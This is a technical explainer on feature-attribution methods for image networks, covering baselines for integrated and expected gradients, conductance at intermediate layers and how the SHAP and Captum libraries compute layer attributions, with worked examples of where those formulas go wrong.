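| Blurred copy | an average of its surroundings | gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Random noise | any colour | some pixels match by chance, unless many draws are averaged |
| Training images | the same pixel in another photograph | depends on which photographs are in the set |

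Averaging over real images largely solves the black-pixel problem, because a pixel that is black in the photograph has another colour in most of the background images. Erion and colleagues illustrate this with white handwritten digits on black. With a black baseline, the empty middle of a 0 gets no attribution. Many other digits have strokes there, so when they serve as baselines, the empty middle can count as evidence for a 0. Likewise, the gap at the top of a 4 can count as evidence against a 9.

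However, averaging over the background set does not always remove the blind spot. In a linear model, each pixel's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value in the set. A pixel at that average gets no credit, just as it would if the average image were the only baseline. For ImageNet, the large photo collection behind the 1,000 categories, Sarpong and Commey describe this average as a uniform grey. In a deep network, the gradients differ from one line to the next, so positive and negative differences rarely cancel completely. Still, a mid-grey object may get less credit than a black or white one that affects the network's output equally.

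The choice of background images also determines what the map explains. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 9 for the photograph, and averages −1 over a mixed set of photographs and 8 over photographs of other cats. With the mixed set, the map divides up the 10-point difference and shows what makes this image more cat-like than a typical photograph. With the other cats, it divides up a 1-point difference and shows what makes this image score higher than theirs. The ears might dominate the first map and hardly appear in the second, because the other cats have ears too.

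Erion and colleagues use the whole training set as baselines by default, but suggest narrower sets for some questions. To find out why a network reads a digit as a 7 rather than a 1, they suggest using only 1s. Similarly, comparing an 80-year-old patient with other 80-year-olds keeps age from dominating an explanation of the patient's risk of death. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies this idea to microscope slides of tissue, using slides without tumours as baselines for slides with them. It argues that a dataset average tends to favour the most common class, and that baselines from the image's own class make the map less informative. The effect of the baselines on the map is a good reason to choose them deliberately, and it makes a map hard to interpret without knowing which ones were used.

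### Whether some baselines are better than others

Sturmfels and colleagues tested baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the pixels that had the highest attributions with an average colour or a blurred version, and measured how quickly the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that the test partly favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. When they instead blanked out a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps. Sturmfels and colleagues do not recommend any baseline as the best.

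*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the choice of baseline matters. It tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, an 18-layer network. The score it used is higher when the network's output rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels are inserted and falls quickly as they are deleted. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with all zeros to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The average colour scored 0.272.

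In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue against weighting every baseline equally. For each photograph, they give more weight to baselines whose maps identify a few pixels that are enough to lower the score. They compared this with equal weighting on seven networks, using a deletion test in which lower numbers are better. Their method improved the result from 0.057 to 0.037 on ResNet101 and from 0.035 to 0.027 on VGG-16. Some improvement was to be expected, because the weights come from a procedure much like the deletion test. On a separate measure of overlap, the gains were smaller, at 6 to 19 per cent. All six baselines were artificial images, such as plain black, white and random noise, so the results may not carry over to a background set of photographs.

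Using real photographs as background images can also cause problems. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background in the image being explained. One likely reason is that a patch of plain sky differs from almost every background image, so the difference factor no longer suppresses it. The cross-fades between two scenes are also unlike the network's training images.

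### Noise gathered along the line

Maps from integrated gradients often have bright specks far from the object. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace some of these specks to the straight line that the method follows to the image. Along this line, the change in the score depends only on the part of the gradient that points in the line's direction. They found that the full gradient was about ten times as large as this part. In one example, the score hardly changed after the first 30 per cent of the line, but the gradients stayed large all the way to the image.

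The score can stay flat even where gradients are large, because the pixels' contributions cancel. If one pixel adds 5 points and another subtracts 4.9, the score moves by only 0.1, but both large numbers appear in the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line tend to point in similar directions, so the noise accumulates rather than averaging out. Averaging over several straight lines reduces the problem, which is an argument for using expected gradients instead of a single baseline.

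Guided integrated gradients changes the path instead. It starts at the baseline, and at each step it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph and moves only the 10 per cent with the smallest gradients towards those values. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have shrunk. The attributions still add up to the difference in scores, because completeness holds for any path.

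One drawback is that the steps must be computed one after another, because the path depends on the network's gradients, whereas the gradient explainer can process 50 samples in a batch. The method also loses linearity, because each logit has its own path. And the path can stray far from the straight line, through images in which some pixels have reached their values in the photograph and others are still close to the baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by making the path pass through fixed points on the straight line, called anchors. More anchors keep the path closer to the line but bring back some of the noise.

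SHAP's gradient explainer uses only straight-line paths. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that their guided method beat related methods in nearly every experiment. In the ResNet18 comparison from *Spectral Integrated Gradients*, its advantage over the straight line depended on the baseline. The guided method was well ahead with a baseline of zeros (scoring 0.254) or the average colour (0.332), but slightly behind with a blurred copy of the image (0.288).

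### Erion and colleagues' experiments

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and a random ranking on 18 benchmarks. The data were artificial, with 60 features, some in groups of three nearly identical features. In each benchmark, they removed or kept features in order of their attributions and measured the effect on the model. They combined these two procedures with three ways of ranking features and three ways of filling in the missing values to get the 18 benchmarks.

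Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. When the features with the largest positive attributions were replaced by their averages, expected gradients scored 3.61, integrated gradients 3.54, plain gradients 0.04 and the random ranking −0.05. Erion and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.00007 that the method would win so often by chance, but they treat the benchmarks as independent trials, although the benchmarks share data and measure similar things. The results, which involve no images, are good evidence against plain gradients but weak evidence that using many baselines is better than using one.

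Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients mainly to influence training. They added a penalty to the training objective for large differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. This penalty requires attributions for every image at every training step, which is too slow with integrated gradients. Expected gradients needs only one random sample per image, with another image from the same training batch as the baseline. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors average out over thousands of training steps. This averaging doesn't help someone who wants to explain a single photograph with a trained network.

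They trained a version of VGG-16 with this penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. The maps became smoother and often followed the object's shape better. The network was also more accurate on noisy images, with more than twice the ordinary network's accuracy at high noise levels, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. A weaker penalty lowered clean accuracy only from 93.0 to 92.5 per cent, but it improved robustness only slightly, as did a penalty on plain gradients. On ImageNet, the preprint reports a drop from 70.9 to 69.9 per cent after one pass through the training images with the penalty, and to 67.4 per cent after a further quarter of a pass with the penalty doubled.

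The penalty rewards smoothness, so the smoother maps are not evidence that the attributions became more accurate. The resistance to noise is more informative, because it shows that training on the attributions changed the network's behaviour as well as its maps.

### DeepSHAP

SHAP's other explainer for deep networks, DeepExplainer, uses a version of DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, which passes credit back from the output to the pixels one layer at a time. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the image and a baseline and records how much each activation differs between them. At a rectifier, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. If the input is −1 for the baseline and 1 for the image, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2, whereas the gradient at the image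 is 1. DeepSHAP combines these ratios across layers to get each pixel's attribution, then averages the attributions over the background set. It doesn't sample random points between the image and a baseline, so a fixed background set always gives the same map for a given image.

The drawback is that the result can depend on how the network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for DeepLIFT with two small networks. One computes *R*(*R*(*x*₁) − 1 − *R*(*x*₂)) and the other *R*(*R*(*x*₁ − 1) − *R*(*x*₂)), where *R* is the rectifier. Their outputs are equal for every input. With an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Expected gradients is an average of integrated gradients, so it also gives the same attributions for both networks.

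## How is a prediction shared out at an intermediate layer?

To learn how a network arrives at its score, we have to look inside it, because pixel attributions cannot show this. One way is to split the network at an intermediate layer and divide the score among that layer's activations.

Let *F* be the function from an image to a logit. The part of the network up to the cut is a function *H*, which turns the image into the layer's activations. The part after the cut is a function *G*, which turns those activations into the logit. Together they give

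$$F(x) = G(H(x)).$$

If the cut comes after the last pooling step of VGG-16, *H* turns 150,528 pixel values into 25,088 activations, and *G* consists of the last three layers. Applying *H* to the baseline image *x*′ gives the layer's baseline activations, *H*(*x*′). These are usually not all zero, even for a black image, because the filters add constants.

### Two lines from the baseline to the image

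Integrated gradients follows a straight line, and at an intermediate layer there are two places to draw it. The simplest choice is to forget about pixels, treat the activations as the input of *G*, and draw the line between the two sets of activations. Writing *h* for *H*(*x*) and *h*′ for *H*(*x*′), the attribution of activation *j* is

$$A_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h' + t\,(h - h')\bigr)\,dt.$$

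This is ordinary integrated gradients applied to *G*. The players are the activations, and the formula uses *H* only at the two endpoints.

The alternative is to draw the line between the images, as before, and follow the activations as the photograph emerges from the baseline. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, named the resulting score conductance. In its simplest form it is

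$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\frac{d\,H_j(\gamma(t))}{dt}\,dt, \qquad \gamma(t) = x' + t\,(x - x').$$

At each point on the line between the images, the formula multiplies the gradient of the logit with respect to the unit's activation by the rate at which that activation is changing.

Both sets of scores are complete, because the chain-rule proof for pixels holds for any reasonably smooth path and applies to *G* just as well. Along a curve *c*(*t*) through the space of activations from *h*′ to *h*, it splits the change in the logit into one number per activation:

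$$G(h) - G(h') = \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(c(t))\;c_j'(t)\,dt.$$

The left-hand side is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). If *c* is the straight line between the activations, then *c*ⱼ′(*t*) is the constant *h*ⱼ − *h*′ⱼ and the numbers are the *A*ⱼ. If *c* is the curve *H*(γ(*t*)), the numbers are the *C*ⱼ. Averaging over a background set works as it does for pixels.

Two ways of dividing a prediction among a layer's activations can add up to the same total and still assign different shares. Suppose the input is a single number *x* that goes from 0 to 1. The layer computes *H*(*x*) = (*x*², *x*), and *G* multiplies the two activations, so the output is *x*³.

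| Line drawn between | Activations at *t* | Gradient of *G* | Rate of change | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (*t*, *t*) | (*t*, *t*) | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Images | (*t*², *t*) | (*t*, *t*²) | (2*t*, 1) | 2/3 and 1/3 |

In both rows, the activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the scores add up to 1. But as the input grows, *x*² rises later than *x*. Most of its increase comes when *x* is already high, so each increase adds more to the product. Conductance therefore gives *x*² the larger share, while the method that follows a straight line between activations doesn't take this timing into account.

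### Conductance as a flow of credit

Dhamdhere and colleagues defined conductance by splitting up the integrated gradients of the pixels. The gradient of the logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over the units of the layer, because a change in the pixel can reach the logit only through them. Each term of the sum gives the part of that pixel's attribution that flows through one unit:

$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

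Suppose two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both go from 0 to 1, and the layer computes *h*₁ = *x*₁*x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁. Multiplying these activations gives *x*₁²*x*₂, which has integrated gradients of 2/3 for *x*₁ and 1/3 for *x*₂.

| | Through *h*₁ | Through *h*₂ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| *x*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

In a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each unit, adding across a row gives the pixel's attribution, and adding down a column gives the unit's conductance. Each cell links one pixel to one unit, so Lundstrom and colleagues add up each unit's cells over a patch of pixels to find which units account for a bright region of a pixel map.

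Applying the definition directly requires computing the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. For the 25,088 activations at the end of VGG-16's convolutional part, that means about 3.8 billion derivatives at every step along the line. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, so they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the obstacle by adding up over the pixels before computing anything. By the chain rule, the sum over pixels of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ is just the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line, which turns the column total into the formula for *C*ⱼ above. In practice, the rate need not even be a derivative. With *n* evenly spaced images between the baseline and the photograph, the score is

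$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\,\bigl[h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\bigr].$$

Each step takes one forward pass to record the activations and one backward pass to the layer, which gives the gradients for all its units at once. In the example with *x*² and *x*, four steps give 0.78 and 0.47, a total that is 0.25 too high, while 100 steps give 0.672 and 0.338.

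Simpler scores for hidden units leave out part of this calculation. Gradient × activation uses a single gradient and can overstate a unit's contribution. If a unit with activation 1.1 feeds into max(*h* − 1, 0), the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1. Conductance from a baseline of zero gives 0.1. Internal influence averages the gradient along the line but leaves out the change in activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this can give the wrong sign. When a unit falls from 0 to −1 and the output falls with it, internal influence is +1 and conductance is −1.

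Completeness applies to the layer as a whole and is little guide to what happens when only some units are switched off. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network for handwritten digits. They took the 10 per cent of units whose activations differed most from those for a black image, reset them to their black-image values, and compared the change in output with the change that the units' scores predicted. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with its default settings. Averaging gradients along the line didn't reduce the error here, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere, since a single gradient fails wherever the network saturates. DeepLIFT was also faster, taking 15 seconds compared with 564 for conductance with only 10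 steps.

### A rule that mixes the two lines

It is easy to mix up the two formulas by averaging the gradients along the line between images and then multiplying by the total change in activation, *h*ⱼ − *h*′ⱼ. In the example with *x*² and *x*, the average gradients are 1/2 and 1/3 and both activations change by 1, so the scores add up to 5/6, although the output rises by 1.

People use the mixed rule, and attribution libraries differ in which of the three rules they apply at a layer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that the mixed rule underlies EAP-IG, a leading method for finding the parts of a language model that matter for a given task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the parts EAP-IG picks reproduce the model's behaviour better than those chosen with a single gradient. But Wu and colleagues prove that the mixed rule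 can rank units wrongly even when their contributions simply add up.

For example, suppose the output is the sum of two branches, *h*₁² and 0.9*h*₂, where *h*₁ = *x*² and *h*₂ = *x*. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the branches contribute 1 and 0.9. The mixed rule gives them 2/3 and 0.9, which reverses their order. Conductance and the straight line between activations both give 1 and 0.9, so the theorem counts against the mixed rule but is no reason to prefer either of the other two.

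The practical gain from conductance was modest. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 sentences for each task and checked whether each rule selected the same connections across the samples. The selections overlapped as much or more with conductance than with the other rule. The selected connections reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well under both rules.

### Activations that no image produces

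In the first example, both activations are 0.5 halfway along the straight line between the two sets of activations. No input produces this pair, because *x*² and *x* are equal only at 0 and 1. Similarly, in a trained network, the points between two sets of activations may not correspond to any image, and training did not determine how *G* behaves there.

The scores can then reflect behaviour that the network never shows. Suppose one unit responds to an edge that gets brighter to the right and another to the opposite edge at the same place, so that no image activates both. Let *G* be the smaller of the two activations, which a few rectifiers can compute, so the logit is 0 for every possible image. If the baseline activates the second unit at 1 and the photograph activates the first at 1, both units are active on the straight line between these two points. The attributions are +1/2 and −1/2,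 which add up to 0, as they should, but reflect an interaction that cannot occur. Conductance follows real images, on which one of the two units is always off, and gives 0 to both.

*Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) avoids impossible combinations in another way. It describes an image by the features of a separate model that can turn features back into an image. When it removes some features, it decodes the result and gives the classifier the decoded image. Because the players are these features rather than the classifier's own activations, the Shapley values show which features of the image matter, but not what happens inside the classifier's layers.

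In conductance, the path through the activations can double back, as Lundstrom and colleagues note, because a unit's activation can rise and then fall as the input changes from the baseline to the photograph. Suppose *h*₁ = 4*x*(1 − *x*) and *h*₂ = *x*, and *G* again multiplies them. At the baseline (*x* = 0) and the photograph (*x* = 1), *h*₁ is 0 and so is the output. Following the straight line between the activations gives both units a score of 0. Conductance gives −2/3 to *h*₁ and +2/3 to *h*₂, because *h*₁ rises while *h*₂ is low and falls while *h*₂ is high. So *h*₁ gets a large negative score even though it is 0 at both ends and raising it could never lower the output.

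That answer is misleading for someone who wants to know which of the activations present in this photograph support the score, and the line between activations suits that question better. Conductance is better for tracing how the pixels' credit passes through the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that conductance follows naturally from integrated gradients, but they do not prove that it is the only reasonable rule.

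### What the choice of layer changes

The two methods can disagree only if both *H* and *G* are nonlinear. If *H* is linear apart from added constants, it maps the straight line between images to the straight line between activations, so the two formulas give the same result. If *G* is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same everywhere, and every path gives each unit its weight times its change in activation.

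| Cut | *H*, left unexplained | *G*, divided among the units | The two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the pixels | nothing | the whole network | agree |
| In the middle | some nonlinear layers | the remaining nonlinear layers | can disagree |
| Just before the logits | nearly the whole network | a weighted sum | agree |

Moving the cut towards the output therefore makes the division less debatable. Just before the logits, even exact Shapley values with the same baseline activations can be computed by simple multiplication. But the scores also explain less. They might show that unit 300 added 2 points to the logit for "cat" without showing why the photograph activated unit 300, and most of the recognition happens in the layers that produce that activation. At the logit itself, a single unit would get the entire score, which would satisfy completeness but explain nothing. Completeness holds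 at all of these cuts, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

Moving the cut across a single rectifier can also change the attributions. Suppose *G* multiplies two activations that both go from 0 to 1, and the first comes from a rectifier whose input goes from −1 to 1. Cutting after the rectifier and following the straight line between activations attributes 1/2 to each unit. Cutting before it attributes 3/4 to the first unit and 1/4 to the second, because the first unit's output stays at 0 for half of the line and then rises twice as fast as it did with the later cut. Conductance is the same on both sides of the rectifier because both calculations include the rectifier's gradient, as part of the activation's rate of change when the cut comes after the rectifier and as part of the logit's gradient when it comes before.

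Two networks that compute the same function can also have different layer attributions. Take a second network that computes *x*³, with activations *u* = (*x*² + *x*)/2 and *v* = (*x*² − *x*)/2 and the output *u*² − *v*². Its layer holds the same information as the first network's layer, since *u* + *v* is *x*² and *u* − *v* is *x*. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, both methods give *u* a score of 1 and *v* a score of 0. In the first network, *x*² and *x* scored 1/2 and 1/2 with one method, and 2/3 and 1/3 with the other.

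For pixels, Sundararajan and colleagues excluded this kind of dependence by an axiom, implementation invariance. Scores for units have to depend on the implementation because the units are part of it, and this dependence is the reason for looking inside the network. Shrikumar and colleagues still list implementation invariance as an advantage of conductance over DeepLIFT. It holds in the narrower sense that, once the functions *H* and *G* are fixed, the scores do not depend on how the other layers compute them. A high score for a unit is evidence about this particular network, and retraining could distribute the same ability differently over its units.

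### Skip connections

So far, we have assumed that everything reaching the logit passes through the chosen layer. Many newer networks, such as the ResNet family, have skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to its output. Only part of the signal then passes through a layer inside the block. The logit becomes *G*(*H*(*x*), *x*), where the second argument stands for whatever bypasses the layer.

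Suppose the layer contains only *h* = *x*², a skip connection carries *x*, and the output is again their product. Conductance gives *h* a score of 2/3. The missing 1/3 belongs to the skip connection, which is not among the units being scored. Using the line between activations also means choosing what the skip connection carries while *h* moves. *h* gets 1 if the skip connection carries its value for the photograph and 0 if it carries its value for the baseline.

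The remedy is to score a set of connections that no path from input to output bypasses. Wu and colleagues, writing about language models, which have skip connections throughout, state that conductance adds up to the full change in output if the chosen connections are together necessary and sufficient for producing it. In a residual image network, the activations just after a block's addition meet this condition unless a longer skip connection bypasses them, but the activations just before the addition do not. If the sum of the scores still differs from the change in the logit as the number of steps grows, part of the signal probably bypassed the scored connections.

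### Networks built for Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values is as infeasible for 25,088 activations as it is for pixels. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) changed the network instead of the approximation. They built networks, called ShapNets, from small modules, usually with two to four inputs each, for which the Shapley formula takes little compute.

A module with two inputs evaluates a small function on all four coalitions, setting absent inputs to a reference value. It then passes on the Shapley values instead of the function's output. In the earlier example of the cat's ear and whiskers, it would pass on 3 for the ear and 2 for the whiskers instead of their joint score of 5.

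The shallow version adds up the outputs of many such modules. The sums are the exact Shapley values of the whole network because of the linearity axiom. However, the network can represent interactions only among the few inputs that share a module. The deep version feeds the Shapley values from one stage into the next, with zero as the reference value. For images, the modules replace the multiplications in a convolution, and every stage keeps a set of numbers for each pixel position. One run therefore produces the class scores along with an attribution map at every stage.

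Stacking makes the attributions inexact. The ear's value of 3 already depends on the whiskers, since it would be 2 without them. Removing that 3 at the next stage is therefore not the same as removing the ear from the image. Wang and colleagues prove that the deep version keeps completeness and assigns zero to any pixel that equals its reference value, but they do not claim that its attributions are exact Shapley values of the whole network. On two small medical and biological datasets, its attributions were several times closer to the Shapley values than DeepSHAP's were for the same networks.

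The networks need about four times as much computation as ordinary ones with a similar number of parameters. How much accuracy they lose depends on the comparison. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used the original code to retest both versions against their own rival design.

| Network | Tested by | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ShapNet | Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 82.1% | approximate |
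| Plain convolutional network of similar size | Wang and colleagues | 99.2% | 80.0% | none built in |
| Deep ShapNet | Chen, Lou and colleagues | 93.9% | 73.5% | approximate |
| Shallow ShapNet | Chen, Lou and colleagues | 40.2% | 20.5% | exact |
| HarsanyiNet | Chen, Lou and colleagues | 99.2% | 89.3% | exact |

In its designers' own test, the deep version was no less accurate than a plain network of similar size. But the best CIFAR-10 classifier at the time reached 99.7 per cent, nearly 18 points more. A rival team's retest was less favourable, even though the team reported the best of ten training runs, but it had less reason to tune the older design. The shallow version's accuracy of 20.5 per cent is barely useful, since guessing among the ten categories gets 10 per cent.

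HarsanyiNet gets exact Shapley values by making each hidden unit work like a logical AND, so that its output is zero if any input it depends on is missing. The Shapley value then splits each unit's contribution to the score equally among those inputs. The image version uses positions in an intermediate layer as the players, instead of pixels. That layer follows an ordinary convolution, pooling step and rectifier. All the channels at one position count as a single player, and the baseline is zero. The Shapley values are therefore exact for *G* but leave *H*, here a single convolutional stage, unexplained.

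## What do the SHAP and Captum libraries do when given an intermediate layer?

People who want attributions at an intermediate layer usually apply a software library to a network they already have, rather than build a new one to get exact Shapley values. SHAP's gradient explainer can do this in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for neural networks. Captum, another library for PyTorch (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), has a function for it called LayerGradientShap. SHAP's TensorFlow code, SHAP's PyTorch code and Captum each use a different formula at an intermediate layer, and only the TensorFlow formula is complete.

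### One example, two different layers

SHAP's documentation demonstrates the method on VGG-16 twice. *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* uses Keras, an interface to TensorFlow, and *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses PyTorch. Both explain the same two photographs with 200 samples each and use 50 ImageNet photographs as the background set. They divide the scores of the two top-ranked classes among the activations that enter "the 7th layer".

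However, the frameworks number their layers differently. Keras counts the image as layer 0 and treats a convolution and its rectifier as one layer, so layer 7 is the first convolution of the third block (the group of layers after the second pooling step). PyTorch numbers the first convolution 0 and counts every rectifier separately, so layer 7 is the second convolution of the second block.

| | Keras version | PyTorch version |
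|---|---|---|
| Grid entering "layer 7" | 56 by 56, 128 channels | 112 by 112, 128 channels |
| Number of activations | 401,408 | 1,605,632 |
| Convolutions before the cut | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Score explained | probability | logit |
| Background images preprocessed | twice | once |

The last convolutional layers are easier to explain than the pixels because they are closer to the output. Both pages introduce their example by saying this of higher convolutional layers, but most of the network still lies after the layer they use. That layer also has more activations to share the score among than the 150,528 pixel values, nearly three times as many in Keras and more than ten times as many in PyTorch.

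The scores differ because the Keras model ends with a softmax and the PyTorch model does not. Suppose "cat" and "dog" hold nearly all the probability, and an activation raises both of their logits by the same amount. The activation gets a positive attribution for each logit but almost none for either probability. Using probabilities also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose there are only two classes, and the difference between their logits rises evenly from −20 to 20 along the line. The probability of the class that gains climbs from 1 to 99 per cent within 23 per cent of the line, so about 46 of the 200 samples supply nearly all of the attribution.

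The double preprocessing in the Keras version looks like a mistake. Keras's preprocessing step for VGG-16 reverses the order of the colour channels and subtracts the average colour of the training images. The example applies this step to the background images and then passes them to a helper function that applies it again. The explained photographs go through it only once. The network receives background images with red and blue swapped and the average colour subtracted twice. A pixel of average colour reaches the network as black, a white pixel as mid-grey, and a dark pixel as darker than any real photograph could contain. The version on e0hyl, the Chinese-language blog that reproduces SHAP's TensorFlow code, preprocesses the background only once.

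A completeness check cannot detect this error. The attributions still add up to the photograph's probability minus the average probability of the background images, even though those images are no longer ordinary photographs.

In both versions, the background set includes the two explained photographs. In PyTorch, about 4 of the 200 samples for each photograph therefore compare it with itself. With a complete formula, these samples contribute nothing, so they shrink the map's values by only about 2 per cent.

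### Three formulas

In SHAP's TensorFlow code, the intermediate layer takes the place of the network's input. The user runs the photograph and the background images through the first part of the network, *H*, and passes the resulting activations to the explainer. The code then blends these activations as it would normally blend images. This applies expected gradients to the second part, *G*, along straight lines between activations, so the attributions satisfy completeness.

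Captum's function instead blends the images, runs the blended image through the network, and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations. It then runs the photograph and the background image through the network separately, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between their activations at that layer. This procedure, the mixed rule, is complete at the pixels because they change along the line at a constant rate equal to the difference between the two images, but activations at an intermediate layer usually change at an uneven rate.

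SHAP's PyTorch code also blends the images and computes the gradient at the blended image. But it then multiplies the gradient by the activation at the blended image, without subtracting the background activation.

The formulas give different results in the earlier example, where the output is the product of two activations, *x*² and *x*. Captum's formula gives 1/2 and 1/3, as the mixed rule does. SHAP's PyTorch code multiplies each gradient by the current activation. At the point *t*, the activations *t*² and *t* have gradients of *t* and *t*², so both products are *t*³, which averages 1/4 over *t* from 0 to 1.

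| Code | Line between | Gradient multiplied by | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, TensorFlow | activations | difference in activation | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Captum | images | difference in activation | 1/2 and 1/3 | 5/6 |
| SHAP, PyTorch | images | activation at the blend | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 |

The output rises by 1, so the last two sums are wrong, and more samples would only bring the estimates closer to 5/6 and 1/2. Yet according to SHAP's documentation, the attributions converge to values that sum to the difference between the expected output and the current one, with no exception given for intermediate layers. According to Captum's documentation, the sum must be very close to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

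Rescaling the attributions to the right total would not fix them, because both formulas can also rank them in the wrong order. In the earlier example, two separate branches contributed 1 and 0.9, and the mixed rule ranked the smaller contribution first. SHAP's PyTorch formula does the same, giving these branches 0.40 and 0.45.

### Without the subtraction, the background is no longer a comparison

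The missing subtraction in SHAP's PyTorch code has a larger effect than Captum's mixed rule. Suppose a logit is the sum of three activations, and each activation changes linearly as the background image turns into the photograph. Captum's formula is then complete, because the gradient is constant, and gives the same attributions as SHAP's TensorFlow code.

| Activation | In the photograph | In the background image | SHAP, TensorFlow, and Captum | SHAP, PyTorch |
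|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| In both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only in the background | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The PyTorch formula gives the largest attribution to the activation that does not distinguish the two images. It also gives a positive attribution to the activation that is missing from the photograph, although its absence lowers the logit. When the logit is a weighted sum and the activations change evenly, the formula multiplies each weight by the average of the activation's values in the two images instead of their difference. Choosing other cats as the background for a photograph of a cat would therefore not remove the features that all cats share from the attributions.

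If a network uses ReLUs and max pooling and has no biases after the chosen layer, the PyTorch attributions add up to the average logit of the blended images. For example, if the logit for "cat" rises evenly from −1 for the background to 9 for the photograph, they add up to 4, whereas complete attributions would add up to 10, the difference between the two logits. VGG-16 has biases, which shift the total further.

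The missing subtraction is probably an oversight. A comment in SHAP's code, which e0hyl quotes, describes the multiplier as the explained input minus the background input, and notes that this input may be intermediate. The PyTorch code also computes the background activations when the user sets up the explainer, but then uses them only to count the background images and size its arrays.

A user can test whether an installed version of SHAP has the problem by giving the explainer a background set that contains only the photograph to be explained. The baseline and the photograph are then identical, so every attribution should be zero. If the version omits the subtraction, each attribution is the activation times its gradient, and many will not be zero.

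Captum passes this test because its difference in activation is zero. Finding its error requires comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. Captum reports the gap between them, called the convergence delta, only on request. It returns one gap for each random sample, and the user has to average them. In the example with *x*² and *x*, single gaps range from −1 to 1 and average −1/6. With Captum's default of 5 samples, the random error of that average is typically about 0.26, which can easily hide the real gap. With 200 samples, the error is about 0.04, and the gap becomes clear. SHAP's gradient explainer has no such option, so users have to run the network themselves on the photograph and the background images and compare the outputs.

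PyTorch users can avoid both problems by splitting the network and making everything after the split a separate model. They compute the activations at the split for the photograph and the background images, and pass these to the ordinary explainer as inputs. Either library then follows the straight line between activations and gives 1/2 and 1/2 in the example. TensorFlow 2 users need a similar step anyway, because SHAP no longer accepts the pair of input and output tensors from the Keras example and requires a function instead.

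### Settings with the same name

Comparisons between the two libraries can also go wrong because, given the same layer, SHAP's PyTorch code explains the activations entering it, while Captum by default explains those leaving it. At layer 7 of the PyTorch model, both arrays have 128 channels of 112 by 112, so their shapes don't reveal the difference. The activations entering the layer have passed through a rectifier and are never negative, but those leaving it can be negative because they haven't yet reached the next rectifier. Captum has a setting to explain the layer's input instead.

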